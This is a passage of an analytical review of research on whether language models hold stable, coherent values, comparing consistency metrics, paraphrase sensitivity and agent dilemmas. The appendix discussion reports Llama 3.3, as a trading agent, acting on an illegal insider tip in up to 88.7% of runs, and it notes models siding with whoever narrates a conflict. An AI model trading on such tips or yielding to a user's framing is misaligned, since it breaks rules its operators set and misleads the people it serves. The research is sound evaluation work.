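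Changing the format altered the models' answers more than changing the phrasing did. Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to write something like a blog post that took a clear stance on each proposition. The usual answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never the reverse. They describe this as a shift towards right-leaning and libertarian answers. But a new political outlook should also have turned some disagreements into agreements, so the models may have tended to agree in multiple-choice tests or to disagree in essays. Either tendency would support the sceptics, because the format would then determine the answer. Mistral agreed with at least one proposition under all ten multiple-choice phrasings and disagreed with it under all ten essay prompts, so its opinion would have appeared perfectly stable in a test that used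 only one of the formats.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing research in which models leaned in the same political direction across many questionnaires. If that finding holds, an overall leaning may be real even where single answers are unreliable, because averaging many answers reduces error, as it does in surveys of people. But averaging would not remove a habit that all the questionnaires bring out, such as a tendency to agree.

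Khan and colleagues found similar effects in questions from international opinion surveys. When they reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text, the average answer often moved by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between countries is 0.114, but this comparison makes the shift look larger than it is. Neighbouring options on these four-point scales are 0.33 apart, so 0.114 is about a third of a step, and averages for whole countries differ much less than individual people do. A fairer comparison would be with how far people's own answers move when the options are reversed.

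Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o, when forced to choose, valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also obtained an unequal ranking when they offered four options, none of them neutral. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between the eleven countries. They conclude that the model constructs its answers to fit how the question is asked.

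The result discredits the ranking, but it does not show that GPT-4o has no value here. Treating lives equally is a recognisable moral position, and the model took it whenever the options allowed. But the model may only have been picking the safe middle option. Offering it a choice between saving ten lives in one country and one life in another could test this. A model that valued lives equally would save the ten, while one that habitually picked the middle option would still express no preference.

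### How consistent models are beside people

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) is the most direct reply to the sceptics. They put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to several models and checked whether the answers agreed across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations into four languages. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent on all of these. Moore and colleagues also tested 165 people on paraphrases and related questions, and the models were at least as consistent as the people.

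Moore and colleagues disagree with Röttger and colleagues partly because the two groups use different metrics. Moore and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model gives to each answer, using a score that is 0 when the probabilities are identical and about 0.46 when a model switches completely between two answers. If a model finds two answers almost equally likely and a small shift reverses their order, this score barely rises, but Röttger and colleagues would count a contradiction. Moore and colleagues also tested larger models.

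Moore and colleagues' comparison with people favours the models, because they had no probabilities for their human participants and so treated each answer as certain. An undecided person who says yes once and no once counts as completely inconsistent, while an equally undecided model whose probabilities stay near 50% counts as consistent. On related questions about controversial American topics, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3, an open model from Meta, but some of that gap may come from the scoring.

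One of their findings is also a problem for the view that consistency is a sign of firm values. Base models, which predict text and have not yet been fine-tuned into assistants, were mostly more consistent than the assistants made from them. On related questions, the base version of Llama 3 averaged 0.12 and the assistant 0.19, where lower scores mean more consistency, although the base version was less consistent across paraphrases. The assistant's consistency also varied more by topic. It scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, while the base model scored about 0.2 and 0.1.

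A base model's greater consistency is more likely to reflect indecision than firmer values, though Moore and colleagues leave the cause open. It would be odd if a raw text predictor had firmer values than an assistant trained towards particular ones, and a base model that was equally undecided under every wording would score as perfectly consistent, as it would on Libert and colleagues' stability score. If indecision is the cause, a low inconsistency score cannot distinguish one settled outlook from a constant mixture of characters, so it would neither refute the sceptics nor show that the model's values are firm. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value.

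### Whether size, reasoning or memory brings stability

If models are unstable only because they are weak, larger models that reason before answering and can see their earlier answers should be more stable. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), collecting more than two million responses from 25 open-source models with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters. They used two standard personality questionnaires with 71 items in total, each answered on a five-point scale. They put the questions in 250 random orders, wrote 100 paraphrases of each question, and measured how much the answer to each one varied across runs.

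Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 points. Paraphrasing the questions as well as reordering them increased the variation in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the nineteen smaller ones. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the larger models more consistent and the smaller ones much less so. The smaller models may copy or react to their earlier answers, so that a different first question affects every answer after it. Rewriting the questions to suit language models did not significantly change the variation, so questions about human experiences were not its main cause.

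When models wrote out their reasoning, their answers usually varied more between runs, even though many models gave their final answers a higher probability within each run. A near-tie early in the reasoning could explain both results. For this comparison, Tosato and colleagues raised the temperature from zero to 0.6 because reasoning models perform poorly at zero. At that temperature, a long piece of reasoning gives random sampling many more chances to change the outcome.

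Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. The figures do not support such a strong claim. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3, and few people would say it has no stable disposition. The experiment also can't show that the architecture causes the instability, because all the models share the same basic design and the larger ones varied less in their answers. It does show that neither size nor reasoning guarantees a repeatable answer.

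### Preferring A to B, but not a better A

Values should also connect one choice with another. Suppose a model would rather protect a forest than fund a museum. If the forest turned out to contain more species, the model should still choose the forest. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences fit together this way. Their experiment concerns responsiveness, because the change to the option is morally relevant and should count in its favour.

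The researchers built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of a statement, ordered from least to most desirable. They had the models compare every version with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, twenty times each, swapping the order of the two options in half of the trials. As the versions become more desirable, a model should never pick them less often against the same fixed statement. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the pairings of a ladder with a fixed statement met this condition, although the models picked the better of two versions from the same ladder about 97% of the time. A model could therefore prefer one version to another when comparing them directly, yet choose it less often than the other against a third option.

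| Model | Picks the better rung in direct comparison | Sequences with no fall | Sequences with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |

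This is better evidence for the sceptics than sensitivity to wording is, because a model could give the same answer under every paraphrase and still have incoherent preferences. But the test is so strict that even a perfectly coherent model could fail it by chance. If such a model's probability of picking the ladder statement rose steadily from 20% on the lowest rung to 80% on the highest, and its choices were independent draws, twenty trials per rung would produce a sequence without a fall only about 19% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the temperature to zero, and they report that most of the shares were near 0 or 1. A small fall still counts as much as a large one, though, and a curve that never falls fitted the average sequence closely, which suggests that many of the falls were small.

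The test can also be too lenient. A model that rejects the ladder statement at every rung passes, because the statement's share of choices never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices followed the ladder in only 58% of sequences, and its average curve was nearly flat. Some of its apparent coherence may come from not responding to the improvement, perhaps because the fixed statement outweighed the ladder statement at every rung.

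Reasoning raised the pass rate of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, by 17 to 33 percentage points, but the pass rate of GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model, fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. The gains need not contradict Tosato and colleagues, because reasoning can make separate runs of one question differ more while helping a model to weigh the relevant feature in the right direction.

Whether the failures show an absence of values depends on which subjects they occur on. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on statements about life and species but only 39% on those about personal freedom. A model without any values should not do so much better on some subjects than on others. On about 95% of ladders, a statement's position also helped predict choices the researchers had held back. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the weak subjects are those on which the training text itself disagrees.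 That would fit a limited scepticism, in which models have coherent preferences on some subjects and a mixture of other people's preferences on the rest.

### Whether the answers swing around a fixed stance

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, try to reconcile instability with values. They argue that a model's answers vary from run to run, but around stances that resist correction, and they call this resistance rigidity. If they are right, the sceptics are wrong to conclude from this variation that a model has no values.

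To measure swing, they ran each question five times at a temperature of 0.2 and recorded how often the answers differed. More than half of the questions drew inconsistent answers. To measure rigidity, they took the share of runs that gave the most common answer, which they call consistency, and subtracted the share that gave the correct answer:

$$\delta = \text{consistency} - \text{accuracy}$$

If a model gives the same wrong answer in four of five runs and the right one in the fifth, the gap between the two answers' shares is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The average gap was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek V3. Zhang and colleagues read these figures as a sign that the models kept returning to mistaken stances.

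However, the questions asked which emoji belonged with a tweet, so the answers are weak evidence about values. The measure also needs an answer key, which moral questions lack. The gap can't be negative, because the correct answer can never be more common than the most common answer, so mistakes tend to produce a positive gap. A model that guessed at random among twenty emojis would average about 0.24 without having any stance. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored higher than that, so they did repeat some of their errors. But nobody tried to correct the models, and without such pressure the experiment couldn't measure resistance.

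Zhang and colleagues did apply pressure in a later experiment, where they tried to change ten value scores in each of two small models, first with a prompt and then with more resource-intensive methods such as fine-tuning. A prompt alone produced what they considered a meaningful shift in most of the twenty cases, and in 17 of the 20 on a second set of data. The clearest exception was tradition in Qwen2.5-7B, which neither prompts nor fine-tuning moved far enough. A few values in particular models may therefore be rigid, but the models' values as a whole are not.

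Zhang and colleagues' best evidence for a stable centre comes from a survey in which 106 models each answered 242 questions in 625 imagined situations. They scored the answers on ten values and measured how much each model's scores varied. For 11 of 21 representative models, the scores varied less than those of people in any country in their data. This shows that a model's average profile can be fairly steady even when its single answers are not. But one model's scores should vary less than those of a whole nation, whose people disagree with one another. A better comparison would be with one person who answered the same questions in all 625 situations.

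## The view that stability shows only that the measurement repeats

Suppose the program in charge of the chemical plant replies "intervene" to every message. Its flip rate is zero under every rewording, so it is as stable as a system can be. But it doesn't weigh reasons for or against intervening, and it would give the same reply to a message about a broken coffee machine. On the third view, a language model with a perfect stability score might not be weighing reasons either.

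Psychologists call a measurement reliable if it repeats and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, so the faulty bathroom scale is reliable but not valid. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, cites a strict definition of validity, under which the attribute must exist in the system and changes in it must cause changes in the score.

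Reliability still matters, because random error limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. A score's correlation with a perfectly measured criterion can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can have a correlation of at most 0.63. A rather unreliable score can therefore still be informative. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) mentions an earlier comparison of two moral questionnaires that found reasonable validity but low reliability.

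Lin gives a reason to expect reliable but invalid scores from language models. Their training text over-represents majority opinions, and a model that learns this bias will show it in every run. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related difficulty, the "facsimile problem", in which researchers struggle to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. But people also learn their values from those around them, so the origin of a disposition can't settle whether it is a value. A more useful question is whether a model's choices depend on the things the value is about.

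### Four conditions for a coherent set of choices

Someone who cares about preventing poisoning should act the same way however a colleague words the report of a leak, but differently if the leak turns out to be water. Responsiveness means changing one's choice when a morally relevant feature of the case changes, which the one-line program never does. Libert and colleagues use four conditions to test for both parts of this pattern.

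Verdict stability, the score $S$ from the earlier worked example, rules out choices that depend on wording. Monotonicity rules out choices that go back and forth as the stakes rise. If $T$ is the total movement in a model's rate of acting between neighbouring levels of severity, and $N$ is the distance between the rates at the lowest and highest levels, then, apart from a small correction for sampling noise,

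$$M=\frac{N}{T}$$

If a model intervenes in 10%, 30%, 70%, 40% and 90% of runs as a leak gets worse, its rate changes by 140 percentage points in total but ends 80 points above where it started, so $M$ is 80/140, or about 0.57. $M$ doesn't depend on whether the rate rises or falls overall, so nobody has to decide which direction is right. A rate that never changes also scores 1.

Decisiveness, $D$, rules out choices close to a coin toss. Pareto viability rules out choosing an option when another permitted option is better for everyone involved. To test it, the researchers add information that settles the dilemma. In the chemical scenario, either a manager authorises the intervention or the need for it disappears. If $c$ is the share of runs in which the model then chooses correctly, the score is $P=2c-1$. The two kinds of settled case are equally common, so this equals

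$$P=r_{\text{for}}-r_{\text{against}}$$

where $r_{\text{for}}$ is the rate of intervening when everyone favours it and $r_{\text{against}}$ the rate when everyone opposes it. Any system that ignores the added information scores zero. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four, so a zero on one condition makes the whole score zero.

Applying the formulas to some very simple programs shows what each condition rules out.

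| Program | $S$ | $M$ | $D$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always intervenes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervenes under three wordings and never under the other two | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Intervenes only at the second and fourth levels of severity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Intervenes unless the message says there is no need | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program that always intervenes fails only Pareto viability. The program in the last row passes every condition, although it consists of one rule and one exception and its choices don't depend on how bad the leak is. A system may pass these conditions without having any values, although one that fails them lacks a coherent set of choices in that scenario. Libert and colleagues accordingly present the conditions as a minimum for alignment, not a target.

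### Nine models in three scenarios

Libert and colleagues tested nine models as agents that had to decide whether to take one action. Besides the chemical leak, they used two commercial scenarios. In the first, a technical-support agent is told to recommend a better plan to customers whose current one doesn't suit them, and must decide whether to recommend one to a confused elderly customer who has already declined an upgrade because they can't afford it. In the second, a financial service's agent is told to link to the privacy policy, but the customer clearly wants a direct answer about what happens to their data.

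Each scenario had five levels of severity. They ranged from a contained leak to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school in one scenario, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension in another, and from names and email addresses to medical records in a third. Combining these levels with five paraphrases gave 25 versions of each scenario, and each model answered each version 100 times. The settled cases added 50 versions with 20 runs each, for a total of 10,500 runs per model.

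| Model | Chemical leak | Financial service | Plan upgrade | Largest shift from paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 55 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 points |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 86 points |
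| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

Paraphrasing alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted by 99 percentage points at one level of severity. This is the largest of 135 gaps, one for each combination of model, scenario and level, so it isn't typical. Still, eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one scenario and level, far more than sampling error could produce with 100 runs per version.

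Doing well in one scenario did not carry over to the others. The rank correlation between models' scores on the chemical leak and the financial service is about −0.6, and the correlations for the other two pairs of scenarios are about 0.2 and −0.2. With only nine models, even −0.6 could be chance, but these correlations don't support the idea that models have a general competence that applies across scenarios.

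The models also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered the financial customer directly, which made it perfectly decisive. But it often still did so after the legal team reported errors in the documents and the customer asked to read the policy online, and its Pareto viability was only 0.43. GPT-5.4 scored a perfect 1 on Pareto viability in the same scenario, although its choices were erratic in the unsettled version. Oscillation was uncommon, with monotonicity below 0.9 in only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario.

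Six models scored below 0.20 on decisiveness in the financial scenario, which Libert and colleagues take to mean that the same prompt produced opposite choices about half the time. That doesn't follow from the formula, because $D$ uses the average rate over all five paraphrases. As the third row of the table of programs shows, a system that always makes the same choice under a given wording can score 0.04 if different wordings produce different choices. Sensitivity to wording can therefore lower the overall score twice.

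### Whether alignment can apply to such agents

Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply". Alignment means making a system adhere to human norms, values or intentions, and they think a system can't do this if its choices depend on meaningless variation.

The results support a narrower conclusion. Each scenario is designed so that both options are defensible. An agent that switches between them still satisfies a norm that permits either, but it violates a norm that requires one whenever it picks the other. Switching may also be unfair to customers who are treated differently because of a phrase. Small margins between options are most likely in dilemmas, so these scenarios may exaggerate how much wording matters elsewhere.

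An appendix to the same paper covers a case in which one option is plainly wrong. A trading agent receives an illegal insider tip and can act on it. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never did so in 27,000 runs with altered names, formatting and wording, whereas Llama 3.3 made the trade in between 0% and 88.7% of runs, depending on the version of the scenario. Libert and colleagues caution that the three models' adherence to the norm may not extend to new scenarios, because they may have learned to recognise this one, which was already public.

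Perfect stability may also be too much to ask, since people don't have it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites psychological research in which the smell of cinnamon rolls and the level of background noise influenced people's moral judgments. When the researchers added emotional images and stories to moral tests for language models, the models' judgments shifted by more than 30% even in unambiguous scenarios. Few people would conclude from the human findings that humans can't follow norms. But a 99-point swing caused by a paraphrase would be extraordinary in a person.

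Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that tests can understate what models can do. They asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover. Three leading models included 84–89% of the content of lists written by philosophers, although their free-form analyses scored only 68–72% against those lists. This result does little to answer Libert and colleagues, because four small models included 81–86% of the same content. If a model with three billion parameters can name most of the relevant considerations, naming them is probably not the difficult part of choosing consistently.

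Libert and colleagues leave open whether the models have a coherent policy that their errors obscure. If they do, training a model to ignore surface variation could bring that policy out, and alignment would apply to it. If the choices depend on wording and there is no such policy, developers would have to rely on restricting what the agent can do. The data fit both possibilities, so they can't show that alignment is inapplicable, but they do show that in these scenarios a developer could not count on most of the models to follow a norm that requires one particular choice.

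### Reworded cases and reversed values

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result with medical dilemmas. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, they compiled 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. In one, the parents of a premature baby with severe bleeding in the brain want life support to continue, while several clinicians consider it disproportionate. Each choice favours some of four values over others: the patient's autonomy, the patient's good, the avoidance of harm, and justice. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of 25 American physicians chose the same option. Each model was much more consistent across runs than the physicians were with each other. Across twelve models, the median share of cases in which at least nine of ten runs agreed was 82%.

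To test whether this was mere repetition, the researchers altered the phrases that expressed the values and gave the new versions to three leading models. Some versions changed between 20% and 100% of the words in the phrase but kept its meaning. Others reversed the meaning, for instance by making a patient who preferred treatment A prefer treatment B.

| Version of the case | Average flip rate |
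|---|---|
| Unchanged, run again | 3% |
| Reworded, at every strength | under 9% |
| Values reversed | 23% |

The one-line program would score zero in every row, so the gap between the models' flip rates under rewording and under reversal is evidence that their choices depend partly on the content of the cases. The flip rate under rewording alone could not have provided that evidence.

Many reversals give a model no reason to change its choice, so a flip rate of 23% isn't necessarily low for a reversal. Every case has values on both sides, and reversing a phrase that counted against the model's choice makes that choice more attractive. Flip rates also don't distinguish changes towards the option that the new phrase favours from changes away from it. A stricter test of responsiveness would predict the direction of each change and count how often the model moved that way.

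Rewording may have had more effect than Chandak and colleagues suggest. They consider the reworded cases statistically indistinguishable from reruns because a rank-based test found no difference. But the average rate for reworded cases was nearly 9%, almost three times the rerun rate, and a rank-based test can miss an increase that comes from a few very sensitive cases.

The results probably differ from Libert and colleagues' partly because Chandak and colleagues left most of each case alone, whereas Libert and colleagues rewrote whole scenarios. In the insider-trading appendix, changing the name of the stock or the tools had a weak to moderate effect, while changing the wording and sentence structure throughout had a strong one. The two studies also used mostly different models and different tasks, with one asking for treatment recommendations and the other involving the operation of a chemical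 plant. The clinical figures therefore don't guarantee stability when somebody rewrites an entire case.

### Models that repeat the same ranking

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied how models rank many values together. They used a Q-sort, in which participants sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from most to least endorsed. Each column held a fixed number of statements, so moving one up forced another down. Thirty-five people completed the task once, and twelve models completed it ten times at each of two temperatures.

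Zheng and colleagues measured how closely each model's runs agreed, which is a matter of reliability. They then compared the structure of the model's rankings with that of three typical viewpoints derived from the human ones, which they treat as a matter of validity. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The contrast is clearest in these results at temperature zero:

| Model | Agreement between runs | Match with human structure |
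|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | undefined |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more consistent than GPT-5.1 but matched the human structure less well. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B repeated their answers exactly at both temperatures. A program that returned the statements in the order it received them would do the same if that order stayed fixed.

The missing score for Qwen3-32B points to a weakness in the method. Zheng and colleagues derive a model's structure from the differences between its runs, so a model that never varies has no structure to compare. For a model that hardly varies, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the calculation relies on small differences that may be little more than noise. Stability could therefore cause a poor match. Among the nine models with a score at temperature zero, the rank correlation between stability and match is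 about −0.75, which is consistent with this problem.

A simpler comparison avoids the difficulty. The researchers correlated each model's average ranking with each human viewpoint and kept the highest correlation. It never exceeded 0.33 for any model at either temperature, so even the two models that repeated themselves perfectly did not closely match human priorities. But the views of the 35 participants, whom the researchers recruited through personal networks, don't establish which values are correct, and a model could hold firm values that differ from theirs. GPT-5.1's better match is also uncertain, because its average rankings under different wordings of the instructions correlated at only 0.10 at temperature zero.

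### Who decides which changes are relevant

Tests of this kind require someone to decide which features of a case matter, which is itself a moral judgment. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, for example, told a language model to change one "morally irrelevant" detail of each story. They gave the weather, the time of day and minor hobbies as examples, and ruled out changes to relationships, intentions or outcomes. But the time of day is morally relevant in a story about a neighbour who plays the drums.

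In the clinical study, eight physicians labelled the cases again, marking whether each option promoted, violated or did not affect each of the four values. Pairs of physicians gave the same label only 59% of the time, and 83% of their disagreements were about whether an option affected a value at all. When Chandak and colleagues applied the new labels to the same choices, the value that seemed most important to the model changed for six of the twelve models, even though the choices were exactly as repeatable as before.

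One reply is to use only changes that no moral theory could treat as reasons, such as the name of a software tool. Libert and colleagues take this approach to stability and describe Pareto viability as their framework's only normative commitment. They concede that people could dispute who counts as a stakeholder or a legitimate authority. Monotonicity arguably also requires the moral assumption that rising severity changes only one relevant thing. In the financial scenario, more sensitive data gives the customer a stronger claim to a direct answer, but it also makes a mistaken answer more harmful. A thoughtful agent could have reason to change its choice twice as the data became more sensitive, and it would score lower for doing so.

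Researchers can also ask experts whether a change is irrelevant. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, added details to moral stories and had two experts check a sample. After 30 stories, the experts agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. Eight models then listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 stories with and without additions such as irrelevant details, emotional passages or unrelated chats. The lists often changed in length, but their content remained similar. Average similarity scores were 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated stories.

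That is a lenient standard, because a list can omit one decisive consideration and still look much more like the original than a list about something else. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model giving the same generic list every time would pass perfectly. A model can also identify the same features but make a different choice, which may partly explain why emotional distractions shifted judgments so much in the earlier study.

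*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* instead relies on evidence about people, selecting changes of context known to reverse human judgments. This lets researchers measure relevance, but it also reintroduces conformity to human judgment as a standard. If smells and background noise can influence moral judgment, the fact that a change sways people doesn't show that it should.

The most convincing reply is that deciding what matters requires less agreement than deciding what to do. People who disagree about whether to intervene at the plant can still agree that the name of the shut-off tool is no reason either way. Agreement of this kind works well for measuring stability. Measuring responsiveness requires agreement on what does count as a reason, and the physicians' labels show how hard that can be to reach. Where experts disagree, researchers can repeat the analysis under each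 set of labels, as Chandak and colleagues did, and report which findings hold. In their study, the order of the models by distance from the physicians' priorities stayed largely the same, but the complete ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the twelve models.

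## Whether stability to rewording, format and sampling is one property

If a stable choice is a firmly held one, the same choices should be stable under different kinds of small changes. A model that gives the same verdict on a dilemma in every run should also give it when somebody rewords the story or moves the instructions to another part of the prompt. If the results differ between tests, a researcher who reports that a model's values are stable has to say which changes they are stable under.

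The margin calculation leaves both outcomes open, because each kind of change may shift the same margin by a different amount.

### Several kinds of change to the same dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 forum posts from early 2025 and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write eleven altered versions of each. Three versions had a small surface edit. Two retold the story, one in the first person without the forum's language and one in the third person. Six contained a sentence meant to sway the judgment, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Four models judged each version once at a temperature of 0.4, which gave about 129,000 verdicts.

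On a smaller sample, they changed the procedure but kept the story the same. In one condition, the model explained itself before giving a verdict. In another, the instructions moved from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions. In the third, the model saw only the story, and a second model classified its free-form reply as one of the verdicts.

| Model | Three unaltered runs not unanimous | Surface edits | Persuasive sentence | Point of view | Explanation first | System message | No instructions |
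|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

The four models rank differently from column to column. GPT-4.1 was the most stable when researchers reran the original or retold the story, but it changed its verdicts most often after a persuasive sentence. It also changed 39% of its verdicts when its instructions moved to the system message, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each of these percentages is based on 100 stories, so GPT-4.1's true rate could be between about 30% and 49%, but the gap between the two models is too large to be explained by chance. The models' order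 under persuasion is the exact reverse of their order under changes in point of view, although three of the persuasion rates are close together.

The persuasion figures don't measure instability alone, because an added sentence can be evidence. For example, a narrator who admits to having reacted this way before gives the model a reason to assign more blame. In other cases, it is debatable whether the change is evidence. In one story, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, since caffeine makes her anxious, and ended by asking whether this was wrong. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator.

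Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that procedure matters more than any change to the story, but they compare figures from different mixtures of dilemmas. In the full set, 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. The procedure sample took equal numbers from each of four verdicts, so a much larger share of its verdicts were fragile. On an ordinary mixture of stories, the rates for explanation first and the system message would probably be lower.

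The point-of-view figure also mixes a change in narration with a change in the question. The original stories came with the forum's labels, such as "You're the Asshole", while the retold versions asked who was at fault or in the wrong. A person can be at fault without being an asshole, so some verdicts may have changed because the question was different. The first-person version kept the narrator's voice but still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version, so most of the effect may come from the labels and the loss of the forum's language.

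In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict held under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. A researcher who tested only surface edits would have called all of these verdicts stable. The figure doesn't prove that the two kinds of change test different properties, however. The same pattern would appear if stability depended only on how strongly the model favored one verdict, and changing the point of view always had a larger effect than surface edits. A better test is to count the dilemmas where the verdict flipped under surface edits but held when the point of view changed, because there would be hardly any if this were so.

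### How well reruns identify fragile dilemmas

The table compares models, but the first view also predicts which dilemmas will flip within one model. To test this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the 200 dilemmas that each model judged fifteen times. They computed normalized entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against the verdict from run 1, so one unusual run could not raise both measures. The correlation between entropy and flip rate was 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, with the other two models in between.

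The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71 and doesn't explain the difference. The higher figures may come from using the same runs for both measures, which would raise the correlation, so the split-sample figures are safer.

Entropy accounts for about 5% of the variation in flip rates between dilemmas for GPT-4.1 (a correlation of 0.23) and 24% for DeepSeek V3 (0.49). If both measures were normally distributed, the dilemma with the higher entropy in a pair would also flip more often about 57% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 66% for DeepSeek V3, compared with 50% by chance. Reruns can therefore identify a group of dilemmas that is less stable on average, but they only weakly predict how often any one dilemma will flip.

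The true relationship could be stronger than these figures suggest. GPT-4.1's answers hardly ever varied, which leaves little entropy to correlate with flip rates, and judging each altered version only once makes those rates noisy. But noise can also make the relationship look stronger than it is, because a dilemma with high entropy will often seem to flip simply because the model's answer varies from run to run.

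The size of this second effect follows from the curves that van Nuenen and Sachdeva fitted, which put the chance of a flip at 15–25% when normalized entropy is 0.05 and at 35–55% when it is 0.4. If two verdicts compete, an entropy of 0.4 means the model gives one in about 66% of runs and the other in 34%. Two runs of the unaltered story would then disagree 45% of the time, so reruns alone would produce about as many flips at this level. At an entropy of 0.05, two such runs would disagree only about 3% of the time, so nearly all the flips must come from altering the story.

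This weakens the case for using reruns as a substitute for other tests. Rerunning alone may cause most of the flips in dilemmas where the verdict varies across reruns, while dilemmas where it stays the same still flip in roughly one case in five when the story changes. A fairer test would run every altered version several times and compare the most common verdicts.

### Improving one kind of stability without another

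A correlation between two kinds of stability does not establish whether they share a cause. Deliberately changing one gives better evidence, because if they do share a cause, the other should change too.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded in training for how it argued about moral questions, with the model itself as the judge. On the ambiguous scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues wrote, reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of the original model's choices but only 6.6% of the trained model's. In a separate test, the model was given each side's account of a conflict in turn. Training barely changed how often it sided with whoever was telling the story (45.3% of cases before, 44.0% after). The trained model also accepted the user's framing of a problem 4.3 percentage points more often than the original did.

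Putting a few arbitrary worked examples in the prompt reduced order flips to 4.3% without any training, but the model sided with the narrator in 48.8% of cases. A model can thus learn to ignore the order of the options without becoming harder to sway. The result comes from one model, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that both tests measure how firmly a model holds its views.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a way to see how this can happen. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, and two prompts with the same meaning produce lists that differ by some displacement $\Delta h$. For small displacements, the change in an answer's log-probability is approximately

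$$\Delta \log p \approx g\cdot\Delta h$$

where $g$ records how strongly the answer depends on each number in the list. The product can be large, zero or negative, depending on the direction of the displacement as well as its size. Two rewordings that move the list equally far can therefore have opposite effects on the same choice, and stability under one doesn't guarantee stability under the other.

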